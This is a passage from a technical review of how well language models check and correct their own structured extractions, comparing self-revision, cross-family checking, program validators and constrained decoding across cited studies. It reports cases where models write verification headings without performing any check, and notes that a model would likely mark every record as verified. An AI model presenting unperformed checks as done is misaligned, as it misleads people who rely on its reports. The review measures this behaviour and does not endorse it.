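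Nobody labelled the notes for which the model returned nothing, so the number of diagnoses it missed across the full set is unknown. The keyword rules reject any extraction containing phrases such as "history", "treat" or "discuss". Some of those extractions could be correct, but how many is also unknown. Mahbub and colleagues accepted this risk because they considered a false diagnosis more harmful than a missed one.

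### Letting the second call rewrite the record

Most of these checks only delete predictions, but a second call can also revise the record. Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, using 1,530 sentences describing how chemists make zeolites, which are industrial catalysts. The model must identify each event (such as Add or Stir), the word that signals it, and its arguments (such as a material or temperature). In the second call, which the paper calls reflection prompting, the model receives the sentence, the definitions, the first record and a checklist that starts with missed events, and it returns a complete new record.

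The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B, the only small open model tested. The last column shows F1 when the researchers made no second call and instead added two or three worked examples to the original prompt.

| Part of the record | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | 87.7 → 85.5 | 88.4 → 87.3 | 86.5 → 84.8 | 85.4 |
| Signal word | 71.7 → 72.8 | 71.5 → 73.9 | 70.4 → 72.0 | 87.6 |
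| Argument role | 56.8 → 60.0 | 82.5 → 85.0 | 64.3 → 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Argument text | 50.2 → 52.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 | 56.5 → 59.6 | 65.9 |

Revision raised both precision and recall on three of the four parts, which no filter could do. It slightly worsened the event types, which Gemma had mostly labeled correctly at the start. The fix and spoil rates predict this pattern. The examples did better than revision on all four parts with half as many calls.

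Across the six models, revision improved 19 of 24 scores, usually by less than four points. In two cases the printed F1 does not match the precision and recall, so this count relies on precision and recall instead. Rathore and colleagues conclude that reflection gives only marginal gains. They report no margins of error, and their scoring counts the values found in each sentence without checking which event they belong to. Revision could therefore attach a temperature to the wrong event without lowering the score.

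### Revision without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that accuracy on reasoning tasks often fell when models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. Reitich's example of GPT-4 losing accuracy through revision matches their result on school arithmetic. They also pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which is impossible in practice.

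Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, found much the same with newer and larger models. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for facts such as a compound's molecular formula or its formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements). Simple self-critique changed the error rate on formulas by at most one percentage point. On formation energies, it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%.

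They also tried Chain-of-Verification, a more structured method introduced by Dhuliawala and colleagues. The model drafts an answer, plans questions that would test the facts in it, answers them independently, and then revises the draft. Answering the questions separately should make the model less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes. The error rate went from 21.7% to 18.8% on formulas and from 5.8% to 6.0% on crystal structures. On formation energies it went from 31.3% to 29.5%, after allowing for minus signs that the researchers' scoring program misread. They regard all three results as essentially no improvement.

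A check against a database worked much better. It cut the error rate on formulas from 22% to 4%, and across the types of fact, models corrected 80% to 97% of their errors once the check had flagged them and supplied the right value. Flagging alone did not improve accuracy in another test on formation energies. The system flagged answers that varied when the model answered repeatedly, which raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 95% where it could read the values. But the models had never learned the right value and often produced another wrong one.

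### Does it help to have the source in view?

One could reply that extraction is different because the message contains the facts an annotator would use to check a label. The second call in an extraction system has access to those facts, whereas the chemistry models could not check a formation energy by rereading the question.

The results of Gero and colleagues give this some support. Diagnosis codes do not appear in clinical notes, so the model needs to have learned which code belongs to which condition. GPT-3.5 was weak on one set of these codes, and the chain improved its score only from 0.434 to 0.442. On the names of treatment groups, which do appear in trial abstracts, its score rose from 0.512 to 0.575.

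But having the source is not enough. In Zhang's tests on BoolQ, the passage was available throughout, yet revision usually lowered accuracy. Gemma also had each Nepali tweet available when it accepted most of its own errors. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a similar problem with checking facts about users that a model had extracted from their conversations. In one configuration, Llama 3.3 70B caught only 23% of the facts that the conversation did not adequately support. Instructions based on observed errors helped most models catch more, but RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on human judgements, had the best F1.

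A message also doesn't contain the annotators' labelling conventions. The patient who needs flecainide is clearly asking for something, but rereading the message won't settle whether the request counts as Seeking Approval, because that depends on how the annotators distinguished the labels. In this respect the conventions are like the missing formation energy, except that a developer can write them into the prompt.

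This may explain why some checks worked better than others. The Apache critic was given a new rule and a description of common mistakes, and FETA's tagging step gave the model competing types to choose from. The Nepali check added no new information and left out the examples. The explanation is untested because the studies differ in model, task and data as well as in what the second call contains. A test would check the same first-pass records several times, adding or removing the definition, the examples, the quotation and the source text one at a time.

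### What the checker sees and what it costs

| Design | What the second call sees | What it can do | Added calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gero and colleagues | Source, current list, then quoted evidence | Add and delete | At least three per text |
| Wang | Tweet, one definition, one name | Delete | One per name |
| Shlyk and colleagues | Passage, all candidates, one worked example | Delete, after choosing a type | One per passage |
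| Dunivin and colleagues | Email, definition, earlier reason, known mistakes | Delete | One per positive label checked |
| Rathore and colleagues | Sentence, definitions, earlier record, checklist | Add, change and delete | One per sentence |
| Adeseye and colleagues | Transcript and earlier record | Delete, correct counts | At least two per transcript |
| Chain-of-Verification | Draft, then the model's own test questions | Rewrite | Three per answer |

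If the checker sees its earlier reasoning, a persuasive but wrong reason could mislead it again. Dunivin and colleagues instead found that their critic tended to reject a label if any part of the original reason was faulty, even when another part was sound. Repeating the rule against this in the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

On the patient-message test set, which has 1,933 sentences and about 2,700 labels, checking each sentence would add 1,933 calls and checking each record would add about 2,700. The full chain of Gero and colleagues would add at least 5,800. A critic that checks only positive labels adds few calls when each Code in the codebook has its own question and most answers are no. In the Apache emails, only 15% of the first-pass answers were positive, so the critic needed 85% fewer calls than rechecking every answer would have. The reduction would be much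 smaller for a Code as common as `InfoGive`.

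## How checking ability varies with model size and family

The second-call experiments used models of very different sizes, but they also differed in task and prompt, so they can't show how size affects checking. Other researchers have kept the task fixed and varied the checker. Most of them used maths and logic problems, because they could use code to identify the right answers.

### The generation-verification gap

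Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure of how much a model gains from judging its own answers. They call it the generation-verification gap. In their main experiments, they calculated it in four steps:

1. The model answers each question 128 times.
2. The same model judges every answer.
3. Code keeps the answers that pass and discards the rest.
4. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, averaged over the questions.

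A second version, the relative gap, divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a gap of 5 points but a relative gap of 50%, because it removes half the errors.

Song and colleagues mainly tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, and answers that scored at least 8 passed.

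| Qwen-1.5 | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.14 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.84 | 5.5 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.69 | 8.0 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.84 | 8.4 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.47 | 15.0 |

The gap hardly changes above 4B parameters, but the relative gap keeps growing, except for a dip at 7B. Song and colleagues found similar growth in other model families and suggest that the relative gap increases linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

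They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as models with no gain under nearly all methods of judging. Their results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which gained nothing under six of eight variants. Llama-2 7B gained under seven of the eight, though mostly by very little. Qwen-2 0.5B also gained under seven, by up to 4.6 points, so the lack of gains in Qwen-1.5 0.5B cannot be explained by its size alone.

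The method of judging also mattered at larger sizes. Qwen-1.5 14B gained 1.7 points with written scores, but its accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the researchers instead used the probability it gave to the word "Correct" and kept the top fifth of its answers to each question.

The task can also prevent any gain. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the gaps stayed close to zero for models of every size. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Checking a Sudoku grid is easier than filling one in, but it still requires a model to follow the rules carefully.

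### Gemma 3 at three sizes

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether a model can learn from its verdicts on its own solutions. They used logic puzzles in which the model has to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. In the simpler of two methods, the model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. Training then made accepted solutions more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the other method, the model criticised and rewrote its solutions, and learned from cases where it rejected one version and accepted the next.

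The table shows accuracy on new puzzles. For self-judging, it gives the best result across four thresholds for how consistent the verdicts had to be. The last column shows accuracy after the same kind of training with correct verdicts.

| Gemma 3 | Before | Self-judging | Self-revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

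The 12B model's own revisions were almost as useful as correct verdicts. The 1B model gained 0.6 points at its best threshold and got worse at the other three. It could still learn from correct verdicts, so poor checking probably limited its gains.

These results come from further training, so they don't directly measure a check on a finished answer. Qi and colleagues also counted the models' verdicts on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The 1B model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, which gives a true-accept rate t of 0.32 and a false-accept rate f of 0.30. The 4B model accepted 26 and 21, so t was 0.52 and f was 0.42. With samples this small, even the 4B model's ten-point difference between t and f could be due to chance.

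Filtering with a checker that has the 4B model's rates would cut F1 from 0.545 to 0.40 in the earlier example with 60 right and 60 wrong records. Discarding many right answers does less harm when selecting training data, because training needs only some good examples. After one round of training, the 4B model's rates improved to t = 0.62 and f = 0.18, but filtering at those rates would still lower F1 in the example, to 0.50.

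Revision helped the 4B model but not the 1B model. On 100 training puzzles, one round of revision by the 4B model fixed 27 of 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of 59 right ones. The 1B model spoiled about as many answers as it fixed, especially on harder puzzles. It solved only about 21% of even the easiest puzzles, so it had far more wrong answers to fix than right ones to spoil. For the two counts to match at that accuracy, it would have to spoil right answers at nearly four times the rate at which it fixed wrong ones.

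A model of this size can do some kinds of checking, since the verify-first prompt raised the arithmetic scores of Llama 3.2 1B. With that prompt, the model has no correct answer of its own that it could change to a wrong one.

Size doesn't explain all the differences. Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.3% on the same puzzles and reached 19.4% with either method and 30.6% with correct verdicts. It therefore achieved about 16% of the possible gain, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B achieved 62% to 72%. The two models had different training settings, so model family may not account for the whole difference.

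### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues compared checkers from different families directly. For their main comparison, they used 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. All of them had received post-training, the further training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. Each model both answered questions and judged answers, giving its reasoning before a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers then averaged each judge's results over three settings:

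- Self-checking: the judge sees its own answers.
- Same-family checking: it sees answers from other sizes in its family.
- Cross-family checking: it sees answers from other families.

They discarded answers without a properly marked final result, which keeps most formatting failures out of the comparison. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the improvement that the retry formula predicts.

Models that were better at answering were also more accurate judges. However, they accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families.

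To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the models' answers were, using numerical representations of the text. The more a judge's own answers resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. In cross-family pairs, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. This fits the idea that a judge tends to miss errors it would make itself.

However, the comparison probably overstates the advantage of an unrelated judge. A strong model checking other families mostly sees answers from weaker models, which contain more errors and ones that are easier to catch. When it checks itself, the errors come from questions that even a strong model found hard. Song and colleagues found that with a fixed checker, the gap shrinks as the model that wrote the answers gets stronger. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of medical images by giving every judge the same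 wrong answers, and the judges still favoured their own. The bias is real, but the results of Lu and colleagues don't isolate its size.

The study's family labels cause a smaller problem in the opposite direction. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some pairs labeled cross-family are related models. This probably makes the advantage of cross-family checking look smaller than it is.

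Verifier gain can also be too optimistic, because the formula treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and its judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.5. The formula predicts that retrying would raise accuracy from 50% to 64%, but it would actually stay at 50%. The predicted gains did correlate with the actual gains from retrying, which supports using the measure to rank pairs of models, but a correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size.

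Maths and logic problems benefited more from checking than questions about science, social science or common knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, which agrees with the trivia result from Song and colleagues. Labelling patient messages is probably more like answering factual questions, since a model that could identify why a label is wrong would probably not have chosen it.

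### Why the results on scale seem to disagree

One study reports that the benefit of self-checking grows with model size, and the other reports that stronger models gain least from it. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure the benefit differently. Suppose two models check their own answers with the same rates, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, and retry until an answer passes.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
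|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 31% |

The stronger model gains fewer points because it had fewer errors to remove, but it removes a larger share of them. The first result resembles the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues report, and the second resembles the relative gap. If A is the accuracy before checking, then

share of errors removed = A × (t − f) / (t × A + f × (1 − A))

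For any check with t above f, this share rises with A, so the relative gap can grow with model size even if larger models are no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

This effect probably accounts for only part of the growth in Qwen-1.5's relative gap. If the 72B model checked no better than the 1.8B model, the formula would give it a relative gap of about 7%. The actual gap was 15%, so checking probably improved as well. The estimate is rough because the formula again treats all questions as equally hard.

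The studies also used different kinds of models. When Song and colleagues repeated some tests with instruction-tuned models, the growth disappeared in Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen2.5-Instruct. It remained in Llama-2-Chat, but that family has only three sizes.

Newer models may also do some of the checking before the judge evaluates the answer. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more from a separate self-check. That check may add little if the model has already looked for mistakes while answering.

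In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, post-training made models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced their gain from self-checking, while cross-family checking improved. Comparing models before and after post-training holds size and family constant. But post-training also raised accuracy, by an average of 35.4% for Qwen3, which alone would leave fewer errors for a check to catch.

A model that extracts records with an F1 of 0.6 leaves many errors for a second call to correct, though it may misread the same messages again. If the prompt allows only the record as output, Qwen3 also can't write the checks it tends to include while answering. A second call might therefore help Qwen3 more in extraction than it did in these tests, but Lu and colleagues did not test that.

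### Writing a heading and carrying out a check

A model can write "let me verify" and then repeat its answer, so searching for such phrases can't show whether it checked anything. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, counted the phrases and actual checks separately. The study gave models of 0.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters three short reports, each with a flaw in its reasoning. One report's praise for an app was based on an average satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5, but 89% of survey respondents used the app daily, compared with 22% of all users.

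The main prompt set out a seven-step protocol that told the model to state its claim, make a prediction, work step by step, audit the data, verify the key results by another method, state the limits of its conclusion and list any untested predictions. Yin recorded whether the response had a section on predictions or limits, as the protocol required, and whether the model had actually carried out a diagnostic check. The table combines results from the four models of 3B parameters or more, which answered each task five times.

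| Prompt | Has a protocol section | Carries out a check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Seven-step protocol | 60 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Protocol with added rules for missing information | 60 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Instruction to declare missing information | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The seven-step protocol changed the layout of every response but did not increase the number of checks. Model size made little difference above 3B. The 0.5B model did not write the protocol's sections and carried out no checks under any prompt.

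Even the checks that counted could be poor. One response to the survey report from a 14B model calculated a margin of error for the average score using a baseless assumption about the standard deviation and slightly wrong arithmetic. A correct margin would not have helped, because the problem was who had answered the survey.

The count leaves out some useful criticism. Another report studied only successful startups and concluded that founders need industry experience. A 14B model replied that 3% of the successful founders had lacked that experience and that the sample should include failed companies. Yin rated this a useful judgement but not a completed check. All seven checks in the study came from the survey report, so the other two reports may have contained little to calculate. Checking whether a Sub-code belongs to its Code is much easier, and models might do that more often.

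The study is small, with Chinese prompts, a compressed version of the 32B model, and two AI models as raters. One rater originally credited the protocol with six checks and the other with one, and the final count after a review of the disagreements was one. Even so, the difference between 60 sections and one check is too large for these problems to explain.

Three other tasks left out information the model needed, such as a request to improve a predictive model that included no details about it. If the model being tested asked for more information, an automatic reply told it to continue with what it had. Under the protocol with added rules, the 7B model still withheld an answer in 11 of 15 cases, the 14B model in none and the 32B model in five. Larger models were not reliably better at withholding unsupported answers.

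In structured prediction, then, a developer can't tell from the form of the output whether a verification prompt worked. A model told to fill in a field such as `"verified": true` would probably do so for every record. A more informative prompt would ask for something a check should produce, such as the closest competing label and the words in the message that rule it out. The model could still make up a reason after choosing the label, but a reviewer could at least judge that reason.

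### Checkers for names and labels

*EL4NER* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared small models as checkers in the task of finding names in text. Its system uses three open models, GLM-4-9B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, the last two with about 14 billion parameters each. All three propose names, and the system keeps every proposal. The models then vote on the type of each name. One of the three checks each name and its type, and the system deletes the names that this model rejects.

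| Source of texts | F1 without the check | F1 with the check |
|---|---|---|
| News (ACE05) | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Biomedical papers (GENIA) | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| Social media (WNUT17) | 52.9 | 55.3 |

GLM-4-9B, the checker in these results, did better than both 14B models on news and biomedical papers and about as well on social media. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its training may have included more examples of judging, but they did not test this. They chose it after comparing all three models on the same datasets, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of size and family, because each model comes from a different developer.

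The check in Xiao and colleagues' system had many mistakes to catch, because keeping every proposal from three models produces more wrong names than using one. The names also came from other models, which should make the check less likely to repeat the original error. Both conditions favour a filter. Neither held when Gemma 4 checked its own names in the Nepali tweets, where F1 stayed the same. The system is therefore better evidence for using several models than for having a single model check itself.

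*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tested whether models can find labelling mistakes made by people, rather than labels a researcher had changed at random. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, annotators had decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. A label counted as an error if they later rejected their own explanations for it. About one label in seven was wrong by this standard.

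Each model wrote explanations for each possible label and rated from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supported that label. It rated the explanations one at a time, then alongside its other explanations for the same pair, and finally alongside those from all four models in the study. The table shows how many of the 100 lowest-rated labels were errors. A random selection of 100 labels would include about 15 errors.

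| Model | One at a time | With its other explanations | With all models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 12 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26 | 21 | 22 |

The small models did little better than chance, and the extra explanations did not help them. Only Llama 70B clearly benefited from the explanations. With 100 labels per cell, differences of five or six labels could easily be due to chance.

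Stricter checking did not necessarily catch more errors. As the number of explanations in the prompt grew, Qwen2.5 7B's average rating fell from 0.71 to 0.57, then to 0.38, but it did not find more errors. Llama 8B's average fell from 0.80 to about 0.50, with similar results. These averages measure how readily a model approves, so a developer can't use them to judge its accuracy.

Zuo and colleagues also removed the labels a model had rejected and trained a small classifier on the rest. Filtering with Qwen2.5 7B's ratings, made with all the explanations in view, raised the classifier's F1 from 0.584 to 0.642, slightly more than filtering with the 72B model's ratings did. But the classifier's predictions also moved further from the range of answers that 100 other people gave. Removing the errors that the annotators identified lowered F1 to 0.550. No run removed the same number of labels at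 random, so it is hard to say how much of the 7B model's benefit came from finding mistakes.

### Separating size, family, generation and wording

Few of these comparisons change only one thing.

| Comparison | Difference of interest | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B, Qi and colleagues | Size | Starting accuracy, training settings |
| Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-7B, Qi and colleagues | Family | Size, starting accuracy, training settings |
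| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Lu and colleagues | Generation | Accuracy, amount of reasoning |
| Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 32B, Yin | Size | Compression at 32B, context limit at 14B |
| GLM 9B and two 14B models, Xiao and colleagues | Checker | Size and family together |
| Llama 8B and 70B, Zuo and colleagues | Size | Release (3.1 and 3.3), explanations judged |

The wording of a checking prompt can affect accuracy as much as model size does. Qi and colleagues tried four checking prompts on 60 solutions to the logic puzzles and compared the verdicts with those of a stronger model that had access to the correct answers. Gemma 3 27B's verdicts were right 68.3% of the time with the worst prompt and 90.0% with the best. For the 4B model, the range was 53.3% to 60.0%. With the same prompt, the 27B model scored 13 to 32 percentage points higher than the 4B model, so a study with only one prompt could have reported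 a modest benefit from size or a very large one.

Both models did worst with the prompt written specifically for these puzzles, and the 27B model did best with a general one. Wording mattered less on maths problems, where scores varied by about eight points for the 4B model and four for the 27B model. A developer therefore can't assume that a detailed prompt for the task will make a better checker, or that the best wording for one model will suit another.

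The prompt wording also makes it hard to compare model generations. Gemma 4 accepted a larger share of its own errors on the Nepali tweets than Gemma 3 27B did on trivia questions, but the tasks, prompts and model designs all differed.

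## Checks done by program, compared with checks done by the model

A program validator always gives the same verdict on the same record and takes almost no compute to run, whereas a model's verdict on its own records changes with the model's size, its family and the wording of the question. But the validator can only check records against rules that someone has written in code, so its value depends on how many errors those rules cover and what happens to the records that fail.

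### A validator for patient messages

Suppose a model labels the flecainide request correctly but quotes it as "I need my prescription sent to my pharmacy". A validator for these records would work as follows:

1. **Parse.** The program removes any wrapping around the JSON, such as the backticks that mark a block of code in a chat window, and parses the rest.
2. **Test the labels and the pair.** The Code and Sub-code must be on their lists, and the codebook must permit the pair.
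3. **Search for the quotation.** This record fails here, because the patient wrote "the pharmacy".
4. **Accept, drop or retry.** The program accepts records that pass every test. It drops the others or sends them back to the model with an error message, such as "Span not found in message".

Dropping this record would lose two correct labels because of one altered word. A retry could save the record, but it requires another call, and the model might change the labels while correcting the quotation. The program can prevent this by taking only the new Span and keeping the old labels. It runs all the tests again after a retry and needs a limit on the number of attempts.

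### Exact and approximate matching

An exact search rejects even harmless alterations. The repair program that White and Shimorina use compares the quotation with every run of consecutive words in the source. It measures closeness by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. If a review says "New Yrok Citee" and the model writes "New York City", the program restores the misspelt original. The altered pharmacy quotation is three edits away from the patient's 43-character wording, so the program would restore that too.

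Some passage is always the closest, so if the model invented the quotation, the program would attach real words that the model never chose, and the record would pass. A maximum distance prevents the worst cases, but no threshold separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Changing "15 mg" to "50 mg" takes two edits, while tidying a patient's grammar can take more. Replacing a near match with the source text is therefore safer than accepting it unchanged, since the reader at least sees the real dose.

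### Label and quotation errors by model size

White and Shimorina counted how often Qwen2.5 models, before fine-tuning, failed such tests on customer reviews. Each prediction needed a category from a list of 14, a target (the thing the opinion is about) and a passage expressing the opinion.

| Model | Predictions | Category not on list | Target not in text | Opinion passage not in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
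| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,936 | 276 | 3,716 | 4,602 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5,129 | 21 | 1,793 | 4,000 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4,152 | 18 | 597 | 734 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5,555 | 0 | 202 | 300 |

Quotations were a much bigger problem than labels. The smallest model got 93% of its opinion passages wrong in this sense and the 3B model 18%, often because the models corrected the reviewers' spelling. Models above 0.5B rarely made up categories. No model had more than 12 unreadable outputs after a software library repaired broken JSON. GPT-4o mini made up no categories because its interface enforces the schema, but the interface did not improve its quotations. Fine-tuning on customer reviews cut the number of faulty opinion passages to 332, 238 and 146 for the three Qwen sizes.

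The researchers then used a program to repair the quotations and scored the results. The untrained 3B model reached an F1 of 1.75 out of 100 when all four fields, including the sentiment, had to match the reference, and 6.44 when the opinion passage only had to overlap. Almost all of its predictions were still wrong, even though almost all had valid categories and, after the repair, real quotations.

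The choice of format also affects how many outputs a program can read. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, by Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, compares JSON, YAML and XML on clinical notes. JSON parsed most reliably. Larger models and targeted prompts made parsing more reliable, while longer documents made failures more common.

### What retries repair

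In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested validation with retries on nine closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models answered questions in three steps: identify the entities, gather facts about them, and answer. Each step had its own schema in the prompt. When an output failed, the program sent back the error message and allowed up to three more attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

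| Failure | Count | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| JSON wrapped in backticks | 681 | 60.5% |
| Field outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unreadable output | 1 | 0.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of these failures, so the shares mostly reflect that model's behavior. By contrast, GPT-4o tended to return the schema itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly exceeded length limits. When Verma rechecked Sonnet's stored outputs against slightly higher limits, all 18 length failures passed.

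Retries repaired 679 of the 704 first attempts that failed. Haiku accounted for 24 of the 25 that never passed, and all 24 ended with a field that was too long. Haiku had wrapped all its first attempts in backticks, which stopped the parser, so the error message didn't mention the length. This delayed the correction. Only 48% of the wrapped outputs passed after code removed the backticks. Verma therefore recommends removing the wrapping before composing the error message, as in step 1 above, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

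Every retry included the error message, so the results don't separate the effect of the message from the effect of another attempt. They also don't cover small open models, which may be worse at using the message. Verma did not check whether the accepted content was correct. After an error message that rejects `PrescriptionRequest` as not on the list, a model can pass the check by writing `InfoGive`, and the validator no longer detects the error.

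### Constrained decoding, token by token

Constrained decoding prevents invalid output during generation. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program keeps track of the current position in the schema, sets the probability of every token that would break it to zero, and rescales the rest. For example, a model that has just written `{"Code": "` might have these probabilities for the next token:

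| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `Prescription` | 0.50 | 0 |
| `Info` | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| `Shared` | 0.20 | 0.40 |

No Code begins with `Prescription`, so the program blocks it, and the model's most likely remaining choice is `Info`. After that, only Codes that begin with `Info` are possible, so the model can no longer choose `SharedDecisionPatient`. It writes `InfoGive`, which passes a validator, whereas without the constraint it would have written something like `PrescriptionRequest`, which the validator would reject.

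The same method can enforce the pairs if the schema lists each permitted combination as an alternative. It could also enforce exact quotation if the program built a new set of rules from each message. It cannot guarantee a complete record, because the model may reach its token limit before finishing it.

### Valid form and wrong content

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured what constrained decoding does to the answers of small models, using four separate measures:

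- **Schema validity:** the share of outputs that parse and fit the schema.
- **Answer accuracy:** the share with the right answer, even if the JSON is faulty.
- **Executable accuracy:** the share that pass a task-specific test of whether a program could use the output and get the right result.
- **Wrong answers in valid form:** the share that fit the schema but fail the test of content.

The "tax" is the accuracy a model loses when a schema is enforced, compared with only prompting for JSON. Gains count as zero. The main test ran Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B on 1,000 short arithmetic, logic and similar problems. In a second test, Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The table shows percentages with the prompt alone and then with the enforced schema.

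| Test | Schema validity | Answer accuracy | Executable accuracy | Wrong in valid form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, three models | 61.5 → 100.0 | 19.7 → 11.0 | 12.0 → 11.0 | 49.5 → 88.9 |
| Main test, Qwen2.5 3B | 82.6 → 98.9 | 39.0 → 23.7 | 39.0 → 23.7 | 43.6 → 75.2 |
| Calendar entries | 100.0 → 100.0 | not applicable | 91.5 → 48.0 | 8.5 → 52.0 |

Constrained decoding hardly changed the average executable accuracy of the three smallest models, but its effects differed widely between them. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and by 12.6 points for the 1.5B model. SmolLM2's accuracy rose from about 3% to 18.7%, because most of its unconstrained output had been unusable. Constrained decoding helps a model that often produces the right answer in the wrong format, and it can hurt one that already handles the format well.

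Part of the loss probably occurs because the enforced schema allowed only an answer, leaving no room for reasoning. In a smaller test with four models, executable accuracy was 24.5% with the prompt alone and 26.8% with the answer-only schema. It rose to 36.5% when the schema included a field for a rationale, and to 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. Ray recommends this last approach and calls it "reason free, constrain late".

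Lack of reasoning can't easily explain the calendar results, because the model only had to copy details from the request. All 104 failures with the enforced schema included a wrong duration. In one, a request for 30 minutes became a valid entry for 180. Without an enforced schema, 17 of the 200 entries had wrong content. All 200 used the required field names, even though the prompt printed in the paper doesn't name fields such as `duration_minutes`. The prompt must have contained more than the paper prints, and it is unclear whether both conditions received the same text. The 43.5-point loss may therefore overstate the effect of masking alone.

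A schema check accepts the 180-minute meeting because any positive whole number is valid. A validator that also searched the request for the duration would reject it. Code can therefore catch some wrong answers that are in valid form, if it compares the record with the source.

### Format rules in the prompt

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared constrained decoding with better instructions. Three small models had to solve GSM8K arithmetic problems and return JSON with a `reasoning` and an `answer` field. An output counted only if the answer was right and the JSON was valid. One prompt was a short request for JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a better one by studying the model's outputs and rewriting the prompt over three rounds.

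| Model | Short prompt | Constrained decoding | Constrained, with task prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 52.5 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 85.8 |

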